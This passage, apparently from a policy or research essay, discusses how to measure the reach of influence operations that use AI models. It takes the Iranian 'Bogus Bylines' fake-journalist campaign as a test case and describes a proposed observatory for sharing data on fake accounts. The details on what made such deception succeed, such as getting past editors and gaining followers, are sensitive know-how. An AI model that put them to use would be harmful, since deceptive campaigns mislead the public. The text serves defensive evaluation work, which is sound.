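Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that used fake journalists, would be a good test case for a reach evaluation. An evaluation that gave its published articles and its social media comments similar scores would clearly be wrong. The evaluator would need people to play the editors, since editors were the operation's main obstacle.

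The 11 rated operations compared earlier are too few for a precise check, because the correlation between test scores and ratings would have to be about 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The ratings also don't measure how many people an operation reached, and they leave out undetected operations. Most of the exposed operations used older models than those developers now need to assess.

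This approach requires no new deception, but companies would have to share data about people who followed or answered the fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies that would collect limited, privacy-protecting data and give approved researchers a secure place to analyse it. It would also publish verified incident reports. To help calibrate a reach test, these reports would need to include how many real followers each account gained, how long it survived, what the operation cost and which model it used.
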